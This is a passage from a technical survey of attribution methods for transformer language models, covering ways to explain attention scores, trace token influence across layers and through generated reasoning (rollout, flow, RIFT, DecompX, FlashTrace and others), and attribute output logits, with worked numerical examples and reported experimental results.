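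Kamath and colleagues can also compute attributions, including negative ones, for the rival sources, but they have to find the important ones by hand. Luger and colleagues point out that this may miss rules such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". A head could follow that rule simply by giving A a higher score, and anyone who studies one pair of tokens at a time would not see it.

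### Attention-causal communication

A different line of work builds the competition into the quantity it splits, and it needs no trained features. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple ones. Applied to the query-key matrix, it gives

$$M = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k^{\top} v_k, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (x_i\cdot u_k)(x_j\cdot v_k)$$

where the $u_k$ are perpendicular directions of length one, as are the $v_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of each pair. A direction on the query side interacts only with its own partner on the key side, so there are no cross terms. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 pairs.

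Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that only a few of the terms that add up to an attention score matter for any one score. On the Mary and John task, they discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. Typically 20 or fewer terms remained, and often just two or three. Which terms remained depended on the input, so they can't be identified from the weights alone.

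The same researchers then developed a method, attention-causal communication (ACC), for finding what caused a head to attend to a token (Franco and Crovella, 2025, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*). ACC looks for the smallest sets of earlier components (embeddings, heads and feed-forward blocks) and directions such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written along those directions.

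Softmax is awkward for this, since it is not linear and one can't simply share out a weight among components. Franco and Crovella's poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* gives the linear replacement, called relative attention. It is the score of the chosen source $s$ minus the average score of the other visible sources:

$$\mathrm{rel}_{is} = s_{is} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq s} s_{ij}$$

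where $n$ is the number of sources. In the toy example, "Sally" has a relative attention of 3 − (0.5 + 0)/2 = 2.75. An interaction that adds the same amount to every source now contributes nothing, as it should.

A source's relative attention is positive whenever it gets more than an equal share, $1/n$, of the attention. This is because its exponentiated score must then exceed the average exponentiated score of the others, which is at least the exponential of their average score. The method splits relative attention over the singular directions, keeps the smallest set that accounts for the total, and divides the result among the components that wrote along those directions. Repeating this for each of these components traces a circuit from a single run of the model. In GPT-2 and Gemma-2, the method also revealed signals that send attention to the sink.

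The converse does not hold. Suppose a source scores 1 and its two rivals score 5 and −10. Its relative attention is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, but its attention weight is only 0.018. A very weak rival can offset a strong one in the average, but the strongest rival matters most in softmax.

### ACC++

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports that relative attention did introduce spurious components into the circuits. The revised method, ACC++, uses the attention weight itself. ACC chose directions first and then components, while ACC++ treats each pairing of a component with a singular direction as a separate candidate, called a signal.

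To rank the candidates, ACC++ applies integrated gradients to the softmax. It multiplies all the attention scores by a number $t$ that rises from 0, where every source has an equal weight, to 1, where the weights are the real ones. If candidate $k$ adds $c_{kj}$ to the score of source $j$, and $p_j(t)$ is the weight of source $j$ along the way, its attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_k = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_{ks} - \sum_j p_j(t)\,c_{kj}\Big)\,dt$$

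The bracket is what the candidate adds to the chosen source, minus the weighted average of what it adds to all sources. The attributions add up to the attention weight minus $1/n$. The formula works for any split of the scores, so we can apply it to the four interactions of the toy example, with "Sally", "Tom" and "sad" as the sources:

| Interaction | Score of "Sally" | Relative attention | Attention weight above 1/3 |
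|---|---|---|---|
| "A name comes next" with "a name" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.090 |
| "A name comes next" with "an aunt's name" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.101 |
| "This word is Aunt" with "a name" | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.045 |
| "This word is Aunt" with "an aunt's name" | 2 | 2 | 0.404 |
| Total | 3 | 2.75 | 0.550 |

The first interaction adds twice as much to the score of "Sally" as the second, but it affects the weight slightly less because it also raises the score of "Tom".

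ACC++ then removes candidates from the top of the ranking, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold, and the removed candidates are the explanation. The procedure runs once for the destination and once for the sources. On the source side, it removes a signal from every visible token at once, because each token's softmax weight depends on the scores of all the others. The threshold is between 1.5 and 2.5 times the equal share, so with 20 visible tokens and a factor of 2.5, the weight has to fall below 0.125. A lower threshold gives larger circuits. Franco and colleagues chose the range from the distribution of attention weights and describe it as a heuristic.

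On the Mary and John task, the average number of connections in a circuit fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B, while the overlap with circuits from earlier studies stayed about the same. Most signals used only one singular direction. Removing some of these signals changed the model's performance more than removing random signals did.

Singular directions come without labels, so Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from texts in which it was strong. A judge model then used the description to try to tell these texts from random ones. For 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strong examples than for the random ones. The test is lenient because a vague description can pass it, and the percentage fell as model size increased,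 which is not encouraging for larger models.

Where the labels work, they show differences that a list of heads would not. One of GPT-2's name-copying heads gets different signals depending on the order of the names. After "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the "second item in a parallel pair", and the copying head matches that mark. If the right answer comes first in the pair, that mark can't identify it, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structures.

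ACC++ stops at feed-forward blocks. If one of them wrote the decisive signal, the method doesn't trace what caused it to do so.

### Contrastive covariance

If one already suspects what a head responds to, there is a more direct way to find it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect many queries $q$, each with a key $k$ that matches it in some chosen respect and another key that doesn't, and keep everything else as similar as possible. They then subtract one average from the other:

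$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top}k \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top}k \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

Here $q^{\top}k$ is the table of products of each query entry with each key entry. Anything the two conditions share cancels out. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the directions in which queries and keys encode the chosen property. The number of directions needed to capture 99% of the squared size of $\Delta C$ is an estimate of how many dimensions the property takes up.

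Lee and colleagues first trained single heads on an artificial task with two hidden properties of known size. The method recovered both sizes as long as the head had enough dimensions for both properties combined. When the head had too few, it encoded the properties in overlapping directions, and the method could no longer separate them.

One study gave Llama 3.1-8B prompts that place nine objects in nine lettered boxes and then ask a question such as which box the jam is in. A head can find the box by order (the jam came second, so it is in the second box) or by the word "jam". Order was encoded in two or three dimensions and the word in nine or ten. When the keys for the correct box and another box had their components swapped along either set of dimensions, some of the attention moved to the other box. Swapping both sets moved most of it.

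These directions can be used to divide the query into an order part, a word part and a remainder, and the attention score divides in the same way. If the directions overlap, the division depends on which part is taken out first. Suppose order corresponds to the direction (1, 0), the word to (1, 1), and the query is (2, 2). For a key of (1, 1), the unscaled score is 4. Taking out order first assigns 2 to order and 2 to the word, while taking out the word first assigns all 4 to the word. Lee and colleagues take out order first because it has fewer dimensions. They also show how much of each score neither property explains, which is a useful check on a hand-picked hypothesis.

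For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this method would require someone to guess that it matters whether a name belongs to an aunt, and to write prompts in which little else varies. QK attributions found that feature without a guess, but only because Anthropic had already trained sparse autoencoders on every layer, and whatever these fail to reconstruct remains unexplained. ACC++ needs only the model's weights and one run on the prompt. It would identify the components that made the heads attend to "Sally", accounting for competition from other words, but it might not provide a description in words of what those components had signalled.

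## Combining contributions across layers

Scores for a single layer show which vectors a destination token read, but not which input words those vectors came from. After the first attention layer, most vectors already mix information from several tokens. Suppose a model has three tokens and two identical layers, and each row of this matrix gives the shares that one position takes from positions 1, 2 and 3:

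$$\hat A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0\\ 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the second layer, position 3 takes 30% from position 2. Half of the vector at position 2 already comes from token 1, so this connection brings 15% each from tokens 1 and 2. Token 1 has the smallest share in the last row alone, at 20%, but the largest, at 45%, when every share is traced back to the input.

Information from different tokens becomes more mixed with depth. In their six-layer model, Abnar and Zuidema found almost uniform attention weights above the third layer, probably because the vectors there all carried similar information. They proposed two methods, rollout and attention flow, to trace attention back to the input.

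### Rollout and maximum flow

Both methods average the attention weights over heads and then give the residual path the same weight as attention:

$$\hat A = 0.5\,\bar A + 0.5\,I$$

where $\bar A$ is the averaged attention matrix and $I$ is the identity matrix. The example already includes this step. A route from an input token to the last position uses one connection per layer, so six routes lead to position 3:

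| Input token | Position after layer 1 | Weights on the route | Product | Smaller weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Rollout adds up the products for each token. Token 1 gets 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.45, token 2 gets 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, and token 3 gets 0.25. Multiplying the layers' matrices gives the same numbers. Each row of each matrix sums to one, so the three totals also sum to one.

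Attention flow treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that each token could send to the last position. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. Token 1 can therefore send 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7, token 2 can send 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and token 3 can send 0.5. Adding up the routes works here because no two routes from the same token share a connection. In deeper models, routes do share connections, so the calculation requires a maximum-flow algorithm. The scores don't sum to one because each is calculated as if no other token were using the network.

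In Abnar and Zuidema's blanking-out test, the last layer's rank correlations were 0.71 for rollout, 0.70 for flow and 0.29 for raw attention weights. On a sentiment classifier, however, none of the three had a correlation above 0.14 with input gradients. They estimate that flow's running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

### Why early tokens score highest

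Token 3 has the strongest single route in the example, at 0.25, but both methods rank it last. Token 1 ranks first because it has three routes, while token 2 has two and token 3 has one. The causal mask creates this imbalance because it allows information from earlier tokens to pass through more intermediate positions.

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, count the routes in a model with $L$ layers. From source position $s$ to destination $t$ there are

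$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

In a 28-layer model, information from the previous token has 28 possible routes to the current token, because it can make the single step forward in any layer. For a token 100 positions back, there are about 3 × 10²⁷ routes.

They then prove what happens if every connection has the same weight $c$, so that no token deserves more credit than another:

- Rollout gives each token $c^L N(s,t)$, which grows roughly like the distance to the power $L-1$.
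- Maximum flow gives $c\,(t-s+1)$, which grows in proportion to the distance.
- The best single route has the same strength for every token.

The maximum flow is $c\,(t-s+1)$. It can't be higher, because only $t-s+1$ of the connections leaving the source lead to positions that can still reach the destination. The flow reaches this limit if $c$ goes to each of these positions in the first layer, stays there until the last layer, and then moves to the destination. This is possible because these routes share no connections.

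Real attention weights aren't equal, but rollout also favours the start of the text for another reason. The first token can read only itself, so any share traced back to it stays there. With ten layers instead of two, rollout would assign 99.3% of position 3 to token 1 in the example.

Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, offer another way to see what rollout measures. They bound how much a small change in a source vector can alter a destination vector $r$ layers later:

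$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_d}{\partial h_s} \right\rVert \le C^r \Big(\prod_{t}(I + A_t)\Big)_{ds}$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $A_t$ is the attention matrix of layer $t$. The right-hand side is rollout, apart from constant factors. A high rollout score therefore means only that a token could have had a large effect.

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on a model without a causal mask. They warned that in a model with one, both methods would favour initial tokens, and they suggested correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to. Metzger and colleagues later built such a correction for flow, requiring that all tokens score the same when all weights are equal. By the formula above, the correction would divide the example's flows by 3, 2 and 1, which gives 0.23, 0.30 and 0.50 and reverses the ranking.

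### The path of least resistance

Jin and colleagues drop the sum over routes altogether. Their method, RIFT, treats each connection as an electrical resistor whose resistance is one divided by its weight. Resistances along a route add up, and a token's score is one divided by the resistance of its easiest route $P$:

$$\mathrm{RIFT}(s) = \Big(\min_{P}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{c_\ell}\Big)^{-1}$$

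where $c_\ell$ is the weight of the connection that the route uses in layer $\ell$.

In the example, the three routes from token 1 have resistances of 1/1 + 1/0.2 = 6, 1/0.5 + 1/0.3 = 5.33 and 1/0.2 + 1/0.5 = 7. The lowest is 5.33, so token 1 scores 1/5.33 = 0.19. Both routes from token 2 also have a resistance of 5.33, so token 2 scores 0.19 too. The only route from token 3 has a resistance of 2 + 2 = 4, so token 3 scores 0.25 and ranks highest.

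A single weak connection gives a route high resistance, since a weight of 0.01 adds 100 to the total. The algorithm finds the best routes by starting at the last layer and working down, storing the lowest resistance from each position to the destination. One pass scores every token in a few milliseconds.

Jin and colleagues had first expected a different electrical measure, effective resistance, to work. It treats current as spreading over all routes at once. In an exploratory phase it proved almost useless. They then fixed their method, baselines and success criterion before collecting the data for the main test.

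### Testing RIFT with token replacements

The main test used 576 prompts and four models: two Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion, and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. Most prompts contained made-up records such as "river: M", and the model had to look up a letter, follow two records to reach it, or recall the first of two conflicting values. The other 128 prompts were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each answer was a single word that appeared in the paragraph.

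For each prompt, Jin and colleagues chose 12 tokens and replaced each one twice with a random token of the same kind, such as another unused letter. They measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed, averaged the size of the two changes, and compared the result with each method's ranking. The average rank correlations were:

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Closeness to the answer position | Rollout | Maximum flow |
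|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookup | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two-step lookup | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| SQuAD questions | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Across the nine combinations of model and prompt type, RIFT's correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. Replacement effects are noisy, and those of two different replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59–0.71. RIFT predicted the effect of one replacement 77–96% as well as the effect of a second replacement of the same token did.

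Maximum flow ranked the tokens purely by position, from earliest to latest, in 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts. In Llama the pattern was weaker but still clear. Rollout also depends on how many layers it includes. In the smaller Qwen3 models, its correlation with closeness to the answer position went from 0.59 after two layers, favouring late tokens, to −0.66 at full depth, favouring early ones.

In 94–100% of prompts, RIFT's best route from the answer-bearing token stayed at that token's position, jumped once to the final position, and stayed there. On the made-up records, 87% of the jumps in Qwen3 happened at one layer, which was layer 20 of 28 in the smaller models and layer 25 of 36 in the larger one. The model may read off the answer at that layer, but Jin and colleagues didn't test this by intervening on the layer.

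A simpler score might do almost as well if one jump is usually enough. One such score, the largest attention weight from the final position to a token across all layers, performed 0.03 to 0.20 worse than RIFT. Scoring a route only by its weakest connection tied with RIFT on four of the nine datasets. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against adding up all routes in these models, but weaker evidence for series resistance in particular.

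Much of RIFT's success also came from separating relevant records from filler. On the made-up records, just marking the relevant tokens would have given a correlation of 0.65–0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19–0.33, although those tokens' effects were small and hard to measure.

Copying a single word is also a task for which one strong route should be enough. The prompts had at most 307 tokens, the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and every answer was a single token. The SQuAD test included only questions that the models answered correctly. Jin and colleagues also didn't test the versions of rollout and flow that correct for position, and RIFT's lead could be smaller against those.

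### Better numbers in the matrices

Another approach keeps rollout's multiplication but improves its inputs. Rollout uses only attention weights and sets the residual path's share at a fixed 50% without measuring it. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the share that other tokens supply in BERT at about a fifth.

ALTI instead multiplies matrices of proximity-score shares, in which a token's own share, including the residual vector, varies with the token and the layer:

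$$R = C^{L}\, C^{L-1} \cdots C^{1}$$

Ferrando and colleagues compared attribution methods in word-deletion tests on BERT, where higher scores are better. ALTI scored 0.317 on short film-review sentences and 0.308 on longer reviews. GlobEnc, which multiplies matrices of Euclidean norms, scored 0.174 and 0.207, and ordinary rollout scored 0.074 and 0.090.

ALTI's rankings were also more consistent than those of gradient-based methods across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. If such models make nearly the same predictions, their explanations should be similar too.

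RIFT benefited much less from better connection weights. Weighting its connections by the lengths of value vectors gave about the same correlations on made-up records and slightly lower ones on SQuAD. The two results aren't directly comparable, since ALTI's tests used BERT-type classifiers without a causal mask, but they suggest that the choice of weights matters more when a method adds up many weak routes than when it looks for one strong route.

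### Following whole vectors

Multiplying attribution matrices across layers accounts for how much each token contributed to a vector, but not for which part of the vector the next layer uses. Suppose position 2 holds the vector (3, 1), of which (3, 0) came from token A and (0, 1) from token B. Measured by L1 norm, A contributed 75%. If a head in the next layer copies only the second entry, it writes (0, 1) to its destination. All of that came from B, but multiplying the shares would still attribute 75% of it to A.

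Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by postponing the scores until the end. They split the vector at each position $i$ into one part for each input token $k$ and send all the parts through the next layer separately:

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}, \qquad z_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j a_{ij}^h\, x_{j\leftarrow k}\, W_{OV}^h$$

Here $z_{i\leftarrow k}$ is the vector that attention writes to position $i$ from input token $k$, summed over all heads and intermediate positions $j$. With the attention weights and normalization scale held fixed, both steps are linear, so the parts still add up to the model's actual vectors. If two routes bring opposite vectors from the same token, the vectors cancel, as they do in the model.

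The feed-forward block needs an approximation, because each neuron applies a non-linear function to its total input. DecompX replaces the function with a straight line through zero and the point where the neuron actually was:

$$g(u) \approx \theta u, \qquad \theta = \frac{g(u_0)}{u_0}$$

where $u_0$ is the neuron's input in this forward pass. Suppose a neuron passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise. If it receives 3 from A and −1 from B, its input and output are both 2, so $\theta$ is 1 and the parts remain 3 and −1. If it receives 1 from A and −2 from B, the total is −1 and the output is 0. Both tokens then get zero, although it was B that switched the neuron off. The parts always add up correctly, but they don't show what would happen without one of the tokens.

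DecompX also distributes the biases over the tokens, in proportion to the absolute value of each part's dot product with the bias. This makes the scores complete, but it credits tokens with constants that the model adds regardless of the input. Leaving the biases out made little difference to the ranking.

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT classifiers by masking the highest-scoring tokens. On film-review sentences, this lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 0.627, compared with 0.416 for ALTI and 0.340 for integrated gradients. DecompX also led on three other datasets, covering textual inference, question answering and hate speech. When they kept only the 10% of tokens that DecompX scored highest in each film-review sentence, accuracy fell from 92.89% to 90.25%.

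Part of DecompX's lead comes from following the vectors into the classifier at the end of the model, a step ALTI leaves out. Removing that step worsened DecompX's results more than removing the feed-forward block did. But even without the classifier, the feed-forward block and the biases, following whole vectors worked better than multiplying norms, as GlobEnc does.

The drawback is high memory use, since the method needs a separate vector for each combination of position and input token. For 1,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 entries, that is up to 4.1 billion numbers per layer. Modarressi and colleagues didn't have the resources to test generative models such as GPT-2.

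### Tracing influence through generated text

Many current models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, then process it as ordinary input when producing the final answer. Tracing the answer back through the layers therefore often ends at the embedding of a reasoning token, such as an intermediate result. The model generated that token in an earlier prediction, so finding which part of the question led to it requires a new trace from that prediction.

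*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in Qwen3-8B on a task that required finding several facts in a long text. It used AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the model. Reasoning tokens received about 80% of the total score, and over 90% when the reasoning was longer. The share of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% for direct answers to below 10% with reasoning.

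Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, had already proposed a solution that resembles rollout, with generated tokens in place of layers. They score the influence of all earlier text on each generated token, set negative scores to zero, and scale each token's incoming scores to sum to one. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence over all routes is

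$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The sum of direct and indirect influence is finite because a token can influence only the tokens after it. Suppose 0.8 of the influence on the answer comes directly from a reasoning token, 0.05 from prompt token P and 0.15 from prompt token Q, and that 0.9 of the influence on the reasoning token comes from P and 0.1 from Q. Q has more direct influence on the answer than P, but including the influence that passes through the reasoning token gives P a total of 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.77 and Q a total of 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.23.

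Walker and Ewetz applied this to five existing attribution methods, scoring whole sentences in four Llama and Qwen models. In all 40 comparisons on school maths problems, it predicted the effects of deleting prompt sentences better than direct influence did, by 16% on average.

### FlashTrace

Scoring every generated token separately takes too long when the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, treats a whole stretch of text as one destination. It adds up the vectors at all target positions $i$, and does the same with what each source token $j$ wrote to them. For one head, with transformed source vector $t_j$,

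$$\sum_i a_{ij}\, t_j = t_j \sum_i a_{ij}$$

The transformed vector is the same for every target, so the method computes it once and multiplies it by the summed attention weights. It then applies the proximity score to the sums. This shortcut can hide contributions. For example, a token that writes (1, 0) to one target and (−1, 0) to another gets a score of zero.

FlashTrace first scores everything that led to the answer. It then makes the reasoning tokens the new target, weighted by the scores they just received, and runs again. If $\rho$ is the share that the reasoning received in the first pass, the final scores of the input tokens are

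$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho\, w^{(1)}$$

where $w^{(0)}$ and $w^{(1)}$ are their scores in the two passes. In the example with P and Q, this again gives 0.77 and 0.23. With longer reasoning, much of the score may still not reach the input. If the reasoning absorbed 90% in both passes, only 10% + 0.9 × 10% = 19% would get there. Further passes are possible, but Pan and colleagues found one repetition sufficient in their tests.

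For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes. It was most useful when the model had to follow chains of variable assignments through a text. In those tests, 51–76% of the relevant tokens ranked in its top 10%, compared with at most 25% for any other method. On competition maths problems, it scored only slightly better than Information Flow Routes on RISE (0.348 against 0.354, where lower is better), which measures how quickly the response becomes less likely as one removes the top-ranked tokens.

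The shortcut reduced accuracy only slightly. On a multi-step question-answering task, tracing every reasoning token separately gave a RISE score of 0.116 and took 11.2 seconds, while FlashTrace scored 0.128 in 0.72 seconds.

### VTRACE and the case for many routes

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models that reason about images. In one example, the answer depends on an officer's cap. The cap ranks 164th among 176 image patches by direct influence. Following only the strongest route through the reasoning raises it to 51st. Adding up all routes raises it to 2nd, because many reasoning words, such as "wearing" and "badge", each carry a little of the evidence.

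Their method, VTRACE, scores each pair of tokens by how far the source's contribution points in the direction of what attention wrote to the destination. Before scoring, it subtracts the average transformed vector of all image tokens or all text tokens, so that only what distinguishes a token from others of its kind counts. It scales the resulting matrix to $\widehat W$ and adds up all routes, with a factor $\gamma$ for each step:

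$$R = \gamma\widehat W + \gamma^2\widehat W^2 + \cdots = (I-\gamma\widehat W)^{-1} - I$$

When all weights are equal, VTRACE's final score cancels the advantage that a sum over all routes gives early tokens, which may explain the apparent conflict with RIFT's results. If every entry of $\gamma\widehat W$ were $g$, the routes from token $r$ to a later token $j$ would add up to $g(1+g)^{j-r-1}$, which grows with distance. The final score multiplies this sum by one plus everything that arrives at $r$ from earlier tokens, a factor of $(1+g)^{r-1}$. The product is $g(1+g)^{j-2}$, which doesn't depend on $r$ because an early token's additional outgoing routes are offset by its having fewer incoming ones. However, this multiplication also gives a token credit for information it merely passed on.

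The method then adjusts the balance between image and text. It measures how the response's probability changes when it masks all the image tokens, all the text tokens, or both. It rescales the image scores to match these changes.

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods, including FlashTrace, on six visual reasoning benchmarks. When they removed image and text tokens in order of score, the area under the probability curve was on average 18.0% smaller than with the best alternative. Restoring tokens in the same order gave a 7.1% larger area. Dropping the indirect routes hurt VTRACE far more than any other change they tried, raising the removal area from 0.187 to 0.273. They leave longer tasks and problems with several images to later work.

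### Flow towards the answer, and signed scores

Generated text also contains false starts and remarks that never affect the answer. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes them from the attention graph by calculating how much of each token's influence can reach the answer, then shifting outgoing weight toward the tokens that lead there. If a token sends a weight of 0.6 to a dead end and 0.2 to a token that leads to the answer, the new weights are 0 and 1.

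One test of the resulting scores used school maths problems and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Blocking attention to the top-scoring 20% of tokens while the model regenerated its reasoning changed 45.9% of the answers. Blocking random tokens changed 29.5%, and blocking the lowest-scoring tokens changed 14.9%. Many high-scoring tokens were punctuation marks, line breaks, operators or recurring variable names, which seem to collect information from the preceding text and pass it on.

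None of these methods carries negative influence from one generated token to the next. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative values would make the totals unstable and cancel real information, and their scores became less faithful when they allowed negative values. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs by working backwards from the response's log-probability and estimating how it would change if the context tokens were masked. In tests that hide a fact in a long text, DeltaTrace found 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace.

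## Attributing a specific output to tokens and heads

Most of the scores so far measure how much a token or head shaped a vector inside the model. They can't show whether that contribution made a particular output word more or less likely. Chen and colleagues tested this on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". *Information Flow Routes* gave the name in Tom's position 7.2% of the credit for predicting "Tom" and the same share for predicting "John".

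To explain why a model outputs a particular token, an attribution score has to use that token's unembedding direction, which is the direction in the residual stream that the model uses to compute the token's logit. The score can be negative, and it changes with the output token.

### Direct logit attribution

The model computes the logit of a word $w$ as the dot product of the last token's final vector $x_T$ with a learned vector $U_w$, the word's output direction. Since $x_T$ is the sum of an embedding and everything the blocks added to it, the logit is also a sum:

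$$\mathrm{logit}_w = x_T\cdot U_w = \sum_c c\cdot U_w$$

Here $c$ runs over every vector written to the last position, including feed-forward outputs and biases. Each dot product is the amount that one vector adds to the logit or subtracts from it. This calculation, called direct logit attribution, requires a fixed scale for the final normalization, as in the earlier splits.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the output directions are (1, 0) for "Italy" and (−1, 1) for "France":

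| Contribution | Logit of "Italy" | Logit of "France" | "Italy" minus "France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, head 1: (3, 0) | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| A, head 2: (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| B, head 1: (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum: (2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The projection onto the sum gave (−1, 1) a score of zero, but here the same vector favours "France" over "Italy" by 3.

Attributing a single logit to tokens can be misleading, because adding the same number to every word's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. GPT-2's logits are often around −100, so a method that divides one among tokens is mostly dividing up an arbitrary offset. When Chen and colleagues applied AttnLRP, a method described below, to the raw logit, its ranking of tokens beat the reverse ranking in only 6% of sentences. After they subtracted the average logit over the whole vocabulary, its ranking beat the reverse in 99%.

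The difference between two logits avoids the problem because the offset cancels. It can also be used to answer a more precise question. For example, *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego et al., 2023) examines why a model prefers "has" to "have" after a singular subject.

### Why probabilities do not add up

Suppose "Italy" and "France" are the only words in the vocabulary and both logits start at 0, so each word has a probability of 0.5. Together, the three contributions raise the probability of "Italy" to 0.881, a change of +0.381. Each contribution alone would change it by +0.498, −0.453 and −0.231, respectively. These changes add up to −0.186, which has the wrong sign.

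Adding the vectors one at a time gives changes in probability that sum to the correct total, but the size of each change depends on the order. The vector (−1, 1) lowers the probability by 0.453 if it comes first, but by only 0.045 if it comes after (3, 0), because "Italy" is almost certain by then.

*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to detect answers that contradict the documents supplied with a question. It follows the blocks in the order the model runs them, applies the output directions and the softmax to the residual stream before and after each block, and treats the change in the output word's probability as that block's contribution. The intermediate probabilities cancel, so the contributions of the embedding, all the blocks and the final normalization add up exactly to the final probability. They would add up even if the intermediate probabilities were meaningless, so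 the exact total isn't evidence that the split is right.

The heads in a block work in parallel, so there is no natural order for them. TPA divides the attention block's change $\Delta P_{\mathrm{att}}$ using each head's direct contribution $z_h$ to the logit:

$$\Delta P_h = \Delta P_{\mathrm{att}}\,\frac{e^{z_h}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

In the example, head 1 adds 3 to the logit of "Italy" and head 2 subtracts 1. Their shares are 0.982 and 0.018, so head 1 gets 0.374 of the increase in probability and head 2 gets 0.007. Lu and colleagues use exponentials because dividing in proportion to the logits becomes unstable when they nearly cancel. However, exponentials give all the heads in a block the same sign, so head 2's score is positive even though it lowered the logit of "Italy".

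TPA then divides each head's score among tokens by attention weight. Token B gets a quarter of head 1's score, or 0.093, although it added nothing to the logit of "Italy". These scores may still help to detect errors. In one detector built on them, a noun was a warning sign if little of its score came from the supplied documents. However, direct logit attribution is a more reliable account of what each token did.

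### ALTI-Logit

Direct logit attribution credits only the last step of a route, so a method that scores input tokens must also pass the credit back through the layers.

ALTI-Logit, introduced by Ferrando and colleagues, does this by combining direct logit attribution with ALTI's matrices of input shares. For each layer, it first calculates how much attention added to the logit from each source position. It then divides that amount among the input tokens in proportion to their shares of the vector at that position. If $t_j^l$ is the vector that layer $l$'s attention wrote from position $j$, summed over heads, and $M_{js}^{l-1}$ is the share of input token $s$ in the vector it read there, the token's score is

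$$\sum_l\sum_j (t_j^l\cdot U_w)\,M_{js}^{l-1}$$

In their illustration, the model is about to predict "time", and two positions add 10 and 4 to its logit. The word "upon" makes up half of the vector at the first position and a quarter of the vector at the second. Its attributed contribution to the logit is therefore 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

The first step depends on the predicted word, but the second doesn't, because ALTI's shares describe the whole vector at a position. ALTI-Logit also treats the attention weights as fixed and doesn't trace contributions back through feed-forward blocks. It assigns whatever these blocks add to the logit at the last position to the blocks themselves, so the token scores alone don't add up to the logit.

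Ferrando and colleagues compared the method with a simpler version that credits the token at each position with that position's contribution. Tracing how information from different tokens mixes at each position helped most when the word that determined the answer was far from the prediction.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) carries the logit backwards through every operation in the model, including the feed-forward blocks. The amount assigned to each number along the way is its relevance. In a linear layer, each output $z_j$ passes its relevance to its inputs $x_i$ in proportion to what they supplied:

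$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_iW_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R(z_j)$$

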